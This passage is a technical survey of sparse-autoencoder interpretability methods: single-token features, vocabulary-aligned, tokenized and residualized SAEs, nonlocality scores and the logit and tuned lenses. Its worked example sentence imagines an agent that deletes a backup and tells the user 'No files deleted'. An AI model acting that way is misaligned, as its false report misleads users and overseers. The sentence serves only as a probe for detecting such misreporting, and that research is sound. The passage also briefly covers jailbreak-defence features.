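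Each feature had to meet three criteria, based on its 20 strongest activations. The gap between the two strongest had to be at least 30% of the strongest. At least 60% of the 20 had to be on one word or its variants, a proportion called lexical purity. The token also had to be a complete word. For example, a feature passes with a gap of 0.4 and a purity of 0.75 if its two strongest activations are 10 and 6 and 15 of the 20 are on forms of "triangle".

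The criteria are somewhat arbitrary. In the study's random model of activations, 1% of gaps exceed 0.77, so a gap of 0.3 is weak evidence on its own. The gap rule also excludes a feature that responds equally strongly to "Manhattan" and "manhattan". Dropping the complete-word rule has the largest effect, raising the count in GPT-2 from 364 to 4,227.

Cho and colleagues give the prevalence of single-token features in GPT-2 as 1.48%. They divided the 364 single-token features from all 12 layers by 24,576, the number of features in one layer. The prevalence is 0.12% across all 294,912 features and 1.35% in layer 0 alone (331 of 24,576).

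The single-token features pointed towards their tokens. The cosine between each feature and the input embedding of the token that activated it most averaged 0.67, compared with 0.39 for the remaining features. The logit lens, which here applies the unembedding to the decoder direction, ranked that token first for 89% of single-token features and 12% of the others. This agreement isn't circular, because the selection used only activations and the cosines used only weights.

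The 0.39 for the other features is far above the chance level of 0.17, but closer to 0.27, the average cosine between two arbitrary GPT-2 tokens. The study also treats the cosine and the logit lens as evidence of alignment with both ends of the model. These measures are less independent than they appear, because the geometric checks centre on GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

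Single-token directions were also more similar to one another, with an average cosine of 0.103, which is 4.7 times the average of 0.022 among the other features. Much of this similarity probably follows from their alignment with token embeddings. If two features each have a cosine of 0.67 with their token's embedding, and the two embeddings have a cosine of 0.27 with each other, the features should have a cosine of around 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.27 = 0.12.

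### Why GPT-2's single-token features are in layer 0

Of the 364 single-token features in GPT-2, 331 (91%) are in layer 0. Layer 1 has 17, and no later layer has more than 4. According to Neuronpedia's *gpt2-small · 0-res-jb* page, the layer 0 SAE takes its input from the residual stream before the first block. This appears to be the main reason for the concentration in layer 0, because the stream at that point contains only the token's embedding and a vector for its position. A feature that fires only on "Manhattan" can help rebuild this input only by pointing roughly along the embedding of "Manhattan". The cosine of 0.67 therefore confirms that the method recovers token directions where they are known to exist, which is useful but unsurprising.

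The Gemma models showed no such concentration. Only 3% of the single-token features in Gemma-2-2B were in layer 0. However, Gemma Scope's SAEs read the stream after each block, so their layer 0 already includes the first block's output. The Gemma counts also come from a different detection method, based on cosines instead of activations.

In GPT-2, the features change abruptly between layers 0 and 1. About 87% of layer-0 features have no counterpart in layer 1 with a cosine similarity above 0.3, whereas 16% of layer-1 features lack one in layer 2. Cho and colleagues also compared the subspaces spanned by the 50 main directions of each layer's dictionary and the next, with a score of 1 meaning that the two are identical. The score was 0.26 between layers 0 and 1 and above 0.9 for each later pair of adjacent layers. Two random 50-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's residual stream would score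 about 0.22, so the first block preserves almost none of the original arrangement.

Gemma-2-2B also scored low at this step (0.23), but its later scores were only 0.34 to 0.51. Its dictionaries change throughout, and the single sharp transition may be specific to GPT-2.

### Removing single-token features

Alignment alone does not show that the model uses a feature, so Cho and colleagues tested this by ablation. Wherever a feature was active, they subtracted its activation times its direction from the residual stream, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the change in the logit of the feature's token. As controls, they ablated other features from the same SAE with similar activations.

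They had to choose features differently for this test because the activation criteria found almost none in Llama Scope. They attribute this to converting those SAEs from TopK to JumpReLU, which altered the activations. The new method selects a feature if its cosine with the nearest input embedding is above 0.2 and the gap between its top two cosines is among the largest 1% in the layer.

The cosine criteria can never select more than 1% of a layer's features, which affects some of the study's comparisons. In several SAE designs trained on the same layer, 0.92% to 0.99% of features met these criteria for single-token features. The study's inference that the sparsity rule makes little difference there is based on these similar shares, but most of the similarity comes from the 1% limit. The study's best-known contrast between SAE suites is that, by the activation criteria, single-token features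 were 46 times as common in Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma-2-9B as in Llama Scope's for Llama-3.1-8B. By the cosine criteria, they were about twice as common (0.55% versus 0.27%), although the limit could hide part of a larger difference.

Removing a single-token feature lowered its token's logit significantly more than removing a control in 178 of 208 layers. These layers come from seven combinations of model and SAE family:

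| Model | SAE family | Input and output matrices | Significant layers | Median change in logit | Token's rank held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | shared | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | shared | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | shared | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | shared | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | shared | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 68% |
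| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | separate | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | Llama Scope | separate | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 96% |

The study describes these features as causally necessary, but the typical effect is tiny outside Llama. A logit change of −0.002 lowers the odds of the token by 0.2%, whereas Llama's −0.374 lowers them by 31%. The test is also narrow. An early-layer feature for "Manhattan" is active just after the model has read the word, so the change in the word's logit shows only whether the model has become less likely to write "Manhattan" again, not whether it can still use the word to answer a question about New York.

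Part of the effect could come from removing any vector that points towards the token's embedding. Cho and colleagues therefore compared each single-token feature with control features whose directions were as close as possible to the same embedding. Single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine layers, but close matches were scarce. In layer 1 of Llama, removing the controls lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features, even though the controls were much less aligned with the embedding. Alignment may well account for a large part of the effect in that layer.

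The effect of depth differed between models. In Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, the average drop grew from 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.26 in the last quarter. Early ablations, however, disrupted the readouts of later layers more. In Llama, the drop was largest in layer 1, at 1.83, and fell to 0.11 by layer 30. Weight tying could explain the difference. Gemma uses the same token vectors for input and output, so a direction near the embedding of "street" also raises the logit of "street", and removing it late lowers that logit directly. Llama has separate input and output vectors, so removing an input direction can affect the output only if later layers would have used it.

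Tying also complicates the study's claim that Llama Scope's features are redundant. Immediately after each ablation, Cho and colleagues applied the logit lens at the same layer and checked whether the token's rank stayed within twice its previous value. It did for 96% to 98% of Llama Scope's features, and they concluded that other features compensate for the missing one. But with separate input and output matrices, the rank could stay stable without compensation, because removing a vector that resembles a token's input embedding may hardly affect a score computed from an unrelated output vector. The large drop in Llama's final logits also fits poorly with redundancy.

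Comparisons within one model give better evidence that the choice of SAE matters. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B each have both Gemma Scope and BatchTopK SAEs, and the study found 627 cases where both SAEs had a feature for the same token in the same layer. Removing the BatchTopK feature lowered the token's rank by an average of 278 places, compared with 196 for the Gemma Scope feature. For the token "al" in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the feature lowered the logit by 2.72 with one SAE and by 0.38 with the other.

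The results also varied with the kind of token. The two SAEs disrupted about the same number of later layers for 93% of the pairs involving code or mathematics, but for only 29% of those involving function words. The sparsity rule alone doesn't explain the differences. Among SAEs of equal width on the same layer, JumpReLU features had larger effects than TopK features, the opposite of what the comparison between BatchTopK and Gemma Scope would suggest. An ablation result for one SAE therefore needs rechecking before it is applied to another.

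### Training features to match tokens

A standard SAE has no reason to put its features near tokens, except where that helps to reconstruct the input. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, added such a reason. Their vocabulary-aligned sparse autoencoder minimises

loss = reconstruction error − λ × (average alignment score of all features)

The second part is the anchor loss. At each training step, the method finds the input embedding nearest to each feature, and the loss decreases as the feature moves closer to it. The embeddings stay fixed, but a feature's nearest token can change during training. After training, the method names each feature after its nearest token.

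Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on the stream after each block of GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. Every SAE had as many features as the model has tokens and allowed 32 to be active at once. They compared VASAE with a standard SAE and with a hard-tied version, whose features are exactly the token embeddings and in which only the encoder learns. These are averages over layers:

| Model | SAE | Variance explained | Loss recovered |
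|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Standard | 0.965 | 0.975 |
| GPT-2 small | VASAE | 0.965 | 0.975 |
| GPT-2 small | Hard-tied | −0.434 | −0.606 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 0.931 | 0.906 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | VASAE | 0.931 | 0.906 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hard-tied | −0.021 | 0.032 |

The hard-tied SAE failed badly. Its variance explained was negative, meaning it did worse than always guessing the average vector, and its loss recovered in Llama was barely better than what replacing the stream with zeros would give. The residual stream evidently isn't a simple sum of a few token embeddings. However, the comparison is a little unfair because the hard-tied SAE has no learned offset and so, unlike the other two, cannot output the average vector.

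VASAE reconstructed the residual stream as well as the standard SAE, and its alignment scores were far higher. Zhang and colleagues count a feature as strongly aligned if its score is at least 0.8. In GPT-2, 89% to 94% of VASAE's features met this threshold in layers 0 to 10, most with scores near 1. The standard SAE's scores clustered around 0.1 to 0.2, as random directions would, and none reached 0.8. Many VASAE features shared a name, so the names covered only 53% to 56% of the vocabulary.

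Alignment was weaker near the output. In GPT-2's last layer, 68.5% of the features passed. In Llama, the usual λ of 0.0001 gave low alignment, and Zhang and colleagues raised it to 0.005. With that setting, 92.8% of the features passed in layer 0, fewer passed in layer 15, and the last layer gave no stable result. The increase barely affected reconstruction in layers 15 and 31, but their comparison omits layer 0, where alignment was strongest.

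In Llama's last layer, input embeddings are probably the wrong vectors to use, since the model is about to apply the unembedding to the stream. Zhang and colleagues leave anchoring to unembeddings for future work. Using input embeddings can't explain GPT-2's weaker results in the last layer, because its input and output vectors are the same. The last layer is hard to reconstruct in both models, and the standard SAE explained only about 82% of its variance in GPT-2 and 61% in Llama.

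### What alignment shows when training rewards it

Because a VASAE is trained with a reward for aligning its features with token embeddings, high cosines between them show that the training worked, not that the model represents its information as tokens. The results with and without this reward can be compared directly in GPT-2, because Zhang and colleagues' layer 0 is the same point in the model as Cho and colleagues' layer 1. Without the reward, 17 of the 24,576 features there met the single-token criteria, whereas about 90% of a larger dictionary trained with it lay close to a token. The two studies used different criteria, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

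The more informative result is that aligning features with tokens did not make reconstruction worse. If most of the features in use can be aligned this way, then token directions can adequately describe the residual stream, even if the model isn't biased toward them. But the published alignment rates may not hold for the features in use, because Zhang and colleagues calculate them over the whole dictionary, including any features that never fire.

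Such dead features could account for many of the high scores. The published description of VASAE's training does not include the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues used to prevent dead features. A dead feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so only the anchor loss moves it, and it can move all the way to a token without increasing the reconstruction error.

The relative size of the two terms adds to this concern. The reconstruction error in GPT-2 averages 2.04 per coordinate, while the anchor term can contribute at most 0.0001. Reconstruction should therefore easily outweigh the anchor for a feature that fires often. But even a tiny anchor term can be enough to align a feature that never fires, because the Adam optimiser used to train these SAEs largely compensates for small gradients. Reporting the alignment rate separately for features that fire would show whether the concern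 is justified.

The case studies show that some strongly aligned features are active. For a sentence that begins "The cafe is located on Baker Street, just around the corner", Zhang and colleagues displayed one feature at each position in several layers. In the shallow and middle layers of GPT-2, the feature names included "located", "location", "Street", "around" and "corner". For a sentence about Nicole Kidman and an award, they included "accept", "awarded", "winner" and "praise". Llama's first layer also gave location words, but its middle layer was less consistent and its last was mostly unstable.

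The display method favours such results. It shows only the strongly aligned feature whose activation is furthest above its average for the sentence. A poorly aligned feature never appears, however active it is, and neither does one that stays equally active throughout, as a feature for deception might. Many of the names also repeat words that a researcher can already read in the input. "Winner" and "praise" are more interesting if the sentence doesn't contain them, but a few chosen examples can't show how often that happens.

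### Which features a token name describes

A token name fits a feature that fires on one word and its close variants, which happens most often in the earliest layers. Cho and colleagues list a feature in GPT-2 that responds to "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular", and "triangle" describes it well. Some of their other names are less accurate. The feature they label "Parks" also fires on "parking", which is related mainly by spelling, and on "Recreation", which is related only by meaning.

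Naming a feature after a token can also leave unclear whether the feature responds to that token or predicts it. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, the Gemma Scope feature closest to "al" has the automatically generated description "the word et". It apparently fires on "et" and helps the model predict "al", as in "et al." A researcher who assumed the feature detects "al" would see a mismatch at every citation, although the model is just predicting the next token.

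Token names suit features that respond to a topic, a grammatical role or a situation least. Such a feature still has a nearest token, but its cosine similarity to that token may be close to chance, or several tokens may score almost the same. Zhang and colleagues treat a token name as a starting point for inspection, not an explanation.

An abstract label can also be wrong when a feature responds mainly to particular tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the features that ranked highest as signs of reasoning in several models. Between 30% and 78% of them relied heavily on a few particular tokens, with the share varying by model, layer and dataset. A short list of words would describe these features more accurately than the label "reasoning".

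The same caution applies to a feature labelled "deception". If its direction is close to the embedding of "lie" and it fires mainly on that word, it will be active whenever a conversation mentions lying, even when the model is telling the truth. If its cosine with the nearest token is well above that of other live features, and the second-nearest token is much further away, the feature may represent only the word. The researcher can then check whether it also fires on deceptive passages that never use the word.

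## Separating the current token from what the context adds

Much of the residual stream at any position encodes the token the model has just read. Researchers looking for information that isn't explicit in the text need to separate out this part, because otherwise most of the active features may describe only the token. Three methods help with this. Tokenized SAEs store each token's usual contribution in a separate table. Residualized SAEs subtract whatever an earlier layer already predicts. Nonlocality, a measure from 2026, scores each feature by how widely it draws on the preceding text, without changing the SAE.

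### How much the token accounts for

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimated how much the current token contributes to the residual stream by removing the context. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of about 38,000 prompts, and also ran each vocabulary item through the model preceded only by the beginning-of-text marker. The cosine similarity between the two sets of vectors was high at every layer of every model they tried.

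High cosine similarities alone are weak evidence, since a model's vectors tend to share a common direction. Stronger evidence is that in over 20% of prompts, the closest bare-token vector was that of the actual last token or a variant differing only in capitals or spacing. This held even for Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the full vector.

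This resemblance persists into the late layers, even though the stream there mostly represents the next token, because the token run on its own has also passed through all the earlier layers. At a late layer, the vector for "Barack" alone probably represents the prediction "Obama", so subtracting it would remove the model's context-free prediction of the next token as well as information about the current one.

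Words and names that span several tokens are an exception. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has a related meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) found that at the last token of such a word, or of a name like "Neil Young", information about the current and previous tokens fades rapidly in the early layers, so a stored vector for "astern" may describe little of what the stream contains at that position.

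Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) report in *Priors in Time* that the vectors at the previous 500 positions can explain up to 80% of the variance of the current one. They trained an SAE variant on Gemma-2-2B that splits each vector into a part predictable from earlier positions and a novel part. On web text, the predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction by length but explained 17% of the variance, while the novel part explained 66%. So most of the vector changes slowly over a passage, but most of the variation from one position to the next is new at each token.

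### Why SAEs favour local features

Ordinary SAEs mostly describe the fast-changing part of the signal. Their activations had a similarity of 0.54 to the fast half and about 0.36 to the slow half, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Lubana and colleagues grouped the positions in a story by their SAE activations, the groups reflected the words at those positions more than the event the story was describing.

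One likely cause is that some token sequences are much more common than others in the training text. Dooms and Wilhelm found that many short sequences are over a million times as common as an arbitrary sequence. An SAE that reconstructs "of the" well lowers its loss many times, whereas a particular combination of distant facts may appear only once. The GPT-2 SAE they examined reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones.

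Sparsity may be another cause. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* illustrates this with a simplified model. Suppose a model writes "wait" whenever it reconsiders a plan, but the rest of the representation varies with the phrasing. The cue "wait" occupies one coordinate with size 1. The rest also has length 1, but is spread over 100 coordinates of about 0.1 each. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.6 shrinks every coordinate by 0.3 and sets those smaller than 0.3 to zero. The cue is reduced to 0.7, while the paper's bound implies that at most 0.3% of the squared length of the rest survives. The SAE therefore keeps the word but loses almost all the other information about the reconsidering. This calculation assumes that no single feature represents the behaviour, so it shows how a bias towards tokens could arise but not how large it is in practice.

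The bias is visible in published dictionaries. In a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2, 76% of features responded to at least one bare token. This category is much broader than single-token features, which are very rare in GPT-2's later layers. It includes, for example, a feature that responds to "weeks", "months" and "years". For about two-thirds of the features that responded to bare tokens, or half the dictionary, at least one of those tokens also matched what activated the feature in longer text.

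Single-token features need not reflect anything the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on models with randomised weights can also have these features, and that they are easy to explain. Only the trained model produced features that fired on many different tokens and still had an accurate explanation.

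Changing what the SAE has to reconstruct can reduce the bias. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, averaged the activations of Qwen3.5-9B over passages of 32 to 512 tokens before training an SAE on them. In a random sample of 1,000 features, 34.8% represented a concept that no simple surface rule could account for, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary SAE. However, a passage has no single current token to compare the features with.

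In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) kept a separate vector for each token but trained a fifth of the features to have similar activations on adjacent tokens. Those features grouped exam questions by subject, while the rest mostly grouped tokens by part of speech.

### Tokenized SAEs

A tokenized SAE adds a lookup table with one learned vector T(t) for each vocabulary item t. The encoder works as before, and the decoder adds the current token's vector to the reconstruction:

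x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec + T(t)

The earlier example with x = (3, 4, 1) shows the intended benefit. An SAE limited to one active feature used it for (3, 4, 0) and missed the third coordinate. If the token produces (3, 4, 0) by itself, the table can supply that part, and the one active feature can represent the third coordinate. This approach is nearly the opposite of VASAE, which pulls the features towards tokens.

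Dooms and Wilhelm start each table entry at half the vector the model produces at that layer for the token without context. The encoder starts at half the transposed decoder, so that the two parts together roughly reproduce the input. Training then adjusts both. The table needs a higher learning rate, up to 100 times the rate for the other parameters, because an entry changes only when its token appears.

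The learned vectors identify tokens well. In GPT-2 small, the researchers took the residual stream at the end of 128-token prompts and found the table entry with the highest cosine similarity to it. That entry was for the correct last token 98% of the time at layer 5 and 88% at layer 10. The bare-token vectors were correct between 35% and 77% of the time. The token's identity is evidently still easy to recover near the end of the network.

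The tokenized SAEs for layer 8 used about 25% fewer active features at equal reconstruction quality. In Pythia-1.4B, replacing layer 12 with its reconstruction raised the next-token loss by 4.5%, compared with 7.6% for an ordinary TopK SAE, though both were trained only briefly. The comparison somewhat favours the new design because the table adds 50,257 vectors to a GPT-2 dictionary of 12,288 features. In a preliminary test, a tokenized SAE with half that many features still beat an ordinary one with 49,152.

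In every tokenized SAE tested on layer 8, fewer than 5% of features responded strongly to any bare token. The researchers also rated 20 features from each of five SAEs without knowing which SAE each came from. Consistency runs from 1 (no pattern) to 5 (no exceptions), and complexity from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning):

| SAE for GPT-2 small, layer 8 | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
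| Public SAE | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| ReLU | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| ReLU with table | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| TopK | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| TopK with table | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The table raised complexity in both designs, but 20 features per SAE is a small sample, and the public SAE came fairly close without a table. The ReLU version with a table seems to be the one whose table stayed at its starting values because of a training mistake. If so, even fixed vectors discourage single-token features. More complex features are not necessarily more abstract, since many of those in the TopK version with a table respond to two-word phrases or punctuation patterns, such as a colon in a time of day.

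A researcher can use the idea without training anything. Running an existing SAE on the token alone, at the same layer, shows which features the token activates without context. Any other features active in the full text depend on the context in some way.

### Residualized SAEs

The token is only one part of what a layer inherits. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, remove everything that a simple function of an earlier layer can predict. They choose a few layers and, for each consecutive pair, fit an affine map (a matrix A and an offset c) from the earlier vector to the later one. They then train the later layer's SAE only on the remainder:

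r = h(later) − (A · h(earlier) + c)

They reconstruct the full vector by applying the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and adding the SAE's output. Each layer has its own SAE, unlike in the multi-layer design described earlier.

In Pythia-1.4B, the chosen layers were 0, 6, 12 and 18. Layer 0 is still close to the token, so the remainder at layer 6 is roughly what the context and later computation have added. At layer 12, however, the method subtracts what layer 6 predicts, including context information already present at layer 6. The features at layer 12 therefore represent what is new since layer 6, rather than what the context adds to the token.

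The residualized SAEs explained less of the variance in the original vectors than ordinary SAEs (78% to 86%, compared with 82% to 90%). But they preserved the model's predictions better in most tests that replaced several layers at once. In Gemma-2-9B, replacing the layers in sequence raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 with residualized SAEs, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary SAEs. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better in this test when few features were active.

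The residualized features were also more useful for classifying text. With 40 active features per layer in Pythia, a classifier using the best five residualized features reached 87.9% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for ordinary features. But residualized SAEs usually did worse at removing an irrelevant attribute from a classifier while keeping the relevant information. Poduval and colleagues suggest that removing several of these features together can also remove information the task needs. Because their map is linear, the features still contain anything that only a nonlinear function could predict.

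### Scoring features by nonlocality

Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, take existing features and measure how widely each one draws on the preceding text. Let z be the feature's activation at the current position and x(t) the embedding at position t. The influence of position t is the squared length of the gradient, which measures how much z would respond to a small change in that embedding:

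J(t) = ‖∂z / ∂x(t)‖²

Dividing each influence by the total gives shares p(t) that sum to 1. The nonlocality is the entropy of these shares:

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The entropy H is 0 bits if one token has all the influence and 3 bits if eight tokens share it equally. The procedure is to find the feature's 32 strongest activations in a set of texts, take the 128 tokens up to and including each one, compute the gradients with a backward pass, and average the 32 entropies. With 128 tokens, the maximum entropy is log₂ 128 = 7 bits.

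In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a feature for the name "Robert" scored 0.98 bits, about what it would score if two tokens shared the influence equally. A feature for expressions of uncertainty scored 5.09 bits, which corresponds to about 34 tokens sharing the influence equally.

Lin and colleagues checked the score by inserting the tokens most associated with a feature into unrelated text. In an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, features that these tokens could activate averaged 4.0 to 4.4 bits, depending on the layer, and features that they could not activate averaged 4.6 to 4.7. When one feature from each group was compared, the one from the second group had the higher score 73% to 84% of the time. The two groups overlap, so the score is better for ranking many features than for deciding what a single one represents. The ranking also depends on the text used. The average correlation between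 rankings from encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and code was 0.72 to 0.88 in three layers of Gemma-2-2B, but only 0.40 to 0.61 in Llama-3-8B.

Features with similar decoder directions tended to have similar nonlocality, whereas features with similar written labels often did not. Here are the scores, in bits, for three features and their nearest neighbours of each kind:

| Feature | Score | Neighbours by decoder direction | Neighbours by label |
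|---|---|---|---|
| The name "Robert" | 0.98 | 1.81, 1.00, 1.50 | 1.00, 4.76, 3.62 |
| Quality or suitability | 1.50 | 1.55, 1.40, 1.53 | 3.93, 4.07, 4.52 |
| Uncertainty | 5.09 | 5.30, 5.41, 3.58 | 3.20, 3.36, 1.44 |

One of the features closest in direction to "Robert" is labelled as being about smoking, so a similar direction does not imply a similar meaning. The labels can also be misleading. The last neighbour of the uncertainty feature is labelled "conditional language indicating possibility or potential outcomes", but its score of 1.44 suggests that it responds mainly to a word or two.

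The score also showed that the effective features in one safety set were mostly markers of position, not detectors of harmful requests. Lin and colleagues reproduced a method that selects features for defending against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Of the 25 features selected, 21 scored zero because they fired almost only at the first position, where there is no earlier text to depend on. Adding the directions of these 21 to the residual stream raised the rate of successful defence from 51% to 91%, while adding those of the other four gave 50%.

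### The three methods on one sentence

In the sentence "The log shows that the agent deleted the backup, then told the user 'No files deleted'", a researcher might read the features at the second "deleted" to find out whether the model represents the backup as gone. Each method could mistakenly discard the evidence because of how it works.

The problem with a tokenized SAE is that the current token names the concept the researcher is looking for. The table entry for "deleted" probably contains much of the direction for deletion, so a separate feature for it is less necessary. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, offer some evidence that words and context share directions in this way. They compared the vector for a country's name with vectors for indirect descriptions, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In 91.5% of the attention heads of an 8-billion-parameter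 Llama, the name was more similar to descriptions of the same country than to those of other countries. These vectors were outputs of attention heads, not the residual stream.

The encoder of a tokenized SAE still receives the full vector, which limits how much information about the current token the features lose. In earlier versions, Dooms and Wilhelm removed the token directions from the encoder too, and a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge then tended not to fire on the words "Golden Gate Bridge". Reading the features at a token unrelated to deletion, such as the closing quotation mark, would also reduce the problem.

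A residualized SAE could lose the fact about the backup for a different reason. Attention may have copied it to this position by layer 6. If layer 12 only carries it forward, the map predicts it and the layer-12 features omit it, even though it is still in the stream. The features might still show a conflict between the two clauses if the model computes that conflict between layers 6 and 12. Fitting the map from layer 0 instead would preserve more of the context, but would again subtract the deletion that the current word names.

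Nonlocality subtracts nothing, so it can lead to a mistake only when the researcher uses it to filter features. Entropy measures how widely influence is spread across positions, but not how far those positions are from the current token. A feature that depends almost entirely on the first "deleted" could therefore score as low as the "Robert" feature and be filtered out, even though it carries the information from the context that the researcher wants. A general feature for computer administration might score much higher and pass the filter. Also checking which positions have the influence would prevent this mistake.

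A simpler check is to change the first "deleted" to "kept" and compare the features at the second "deleted" in the two versions. The current token is the same in both, so its contribution largely cancels out. Any feature that differs must depend on the first clause, though it may be responding only to the first "deleted" as a word and not to what happened to the backup.

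## Reading which tokens a feature promotes

An SAE feature can push a model towards some next tokens and away from others. Researchers identify these tokens with the logit lens, which multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes a feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B whose top tokens include "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen".

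These scores come from the weights alone, so they are the same for every text. The feature's effect on a particular prediction also depends on how active it is at that position.

### A feature's share of a logit difference

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a feature's effect on them depends on how much more it raises one token's logit than another's. For two tokens A and B with unembedding rows u(A) and u(B), let g be the difference u(A) − u(B), with each coordinate multiplied by the gain that the model's final normalisation has learned for it. Besides applying these gains, the usual normalisation only divides the residual stream vector by its root-mean-square size, r.

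The final vector is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction at some layer, the reconstruction error e, and everything the remaining layers add. The logit difference is therefore

logit(A) − logit(B) = [ Σ f(i) (d(i) · g) + b_dec · g + e · g + later · g ] / r

where f(i) is the activation of feature i, d(i) is its decoder direction, and "later" stands for what the remaining layers add. The feature's direct contribution is f(i) (d(i) · g) / r.

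In the earlier example, one feature with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and activation 5 reconstructs x = (3, 4, 1) as (3, 4, 0), leaving an error of (0, 0, 1). If this is the last layer, all the gains are 1, and g = (1, 0, 4), then r is 2.94. The feature contributes 5 × 0.6 / 2.94 = 1.02, which multiplies the odds of A relative to B by about 2.8. The error contributes 4 / 2.94 = 1.36, more than the feature, although it makes up only 4% of the vector's squared length. A list of feature contributions that omits the error term can therefore leave out the largest influence on the choice of token.

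The formula also holds r fixed at its actual value. Removing the feature would shrink the vector to (0, 0, 1) and r to 0.58, which would raise the logit difference from 2.4 to 6.9, even though the feature's contribution was positive. A real feature usually makes up a much smaller part of the vector, so removing it changes r far less. Still, a direct contribution is a share of the existing logit difference, and measuring the effect of removing the feature requires an experiment.

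### Why the reading fails in early layers

A feature's direct contribution to the output doesn't include how later layers respond to the feature. No layers follow the last one, so nothing is missed there, but a feature in layer 3 may affect the output almost entirely by changing what later layers add to the residual stream.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the logit lens as setting all later additions to zero. They found that the lens worked reasonably well for GPT-2 but poorly for several other models. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it favoured some vocabulary items over others regardless of the text, with a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of two Pythia models of very different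 sizes differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. The change in the stream's coordinates from layer to layer, mentioned earlier, adds to the problem.

Liu and Deng found that the logit lens gives coherent tokens, and so a usable reading, for almost no early SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B but for over half of those in the last layer. They counted a feature's tokens as coherent if the top ten had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the feature's scores were concentrated on a few tokens. The cutoffs were the medians at a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, so the trend across layers is more informative than the exact percentages.

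Comparing each feature's encoder row with the input embeddings shows which tokens activate the feature. The trend reversed in this comparison. Many of Llama's early features passed, but almost none did after the first third of the network. An early feature with a meaningless list of output tokens may therefore have a clear list of input tokens.

Gemma-2 differed. It had many coherent output lists in the early layers, fewer in the middle and many again at the end. Its early features may not promote tokens, however, because when a model uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce output scores, a feature that only represents the current token can also have that token as its top output.

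When a feature's output tokens are coherent, the model's behaviour mostly agrees with them. Liu and Deng removed 100 such features per tested layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on the text that activated it most. For comparison, they removed a control feature without coherent tokens that was active at the same position and made an equally large addition to the residual stream. The coherent feature changed the logit more in 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 for coherent features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for controls. These effects are absolute values, and they were measured at each feature's strongest activation, so ordinary effects will be smaller.

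A feature without readable tokens may still have a definite role. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder directions by the query and key matrices of the next layer's attention heads, which determine how much each position attends to earlier ones. They found that features were most involved in attention in the middle layers. If a feature mainly changes where the model gets its information, a list of output tokens won't describe it.

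### The tuned lens

To correct the logit lens, Belrose and colleagues trained a conversion for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(A(ℓ) h + c(ℓ)))

The matrix A(ℓ) translates the coordinates of layer ℓ into those of the final layer, and the constant c(ℓ) approximates what later layers usually add. Training used about 66 million tokens and adjusted both so that the lens's prediction matched the model's final output distribution as closely as possible. The tuned lens predicted the model's output much better than the logit lens and had far less bias. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna, a chat model derived from it.

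Training a lens to match the final output, however, is a poor way to find out what a model represents in its intermediate layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares several lenses on a question whose answer, "red", required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars first. The tuned lens had learned to predict the answer from early signs, so it showed "red" instead of "Mars" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. The logit lens did show "Mars", but it gave only word fragments before about 58%.

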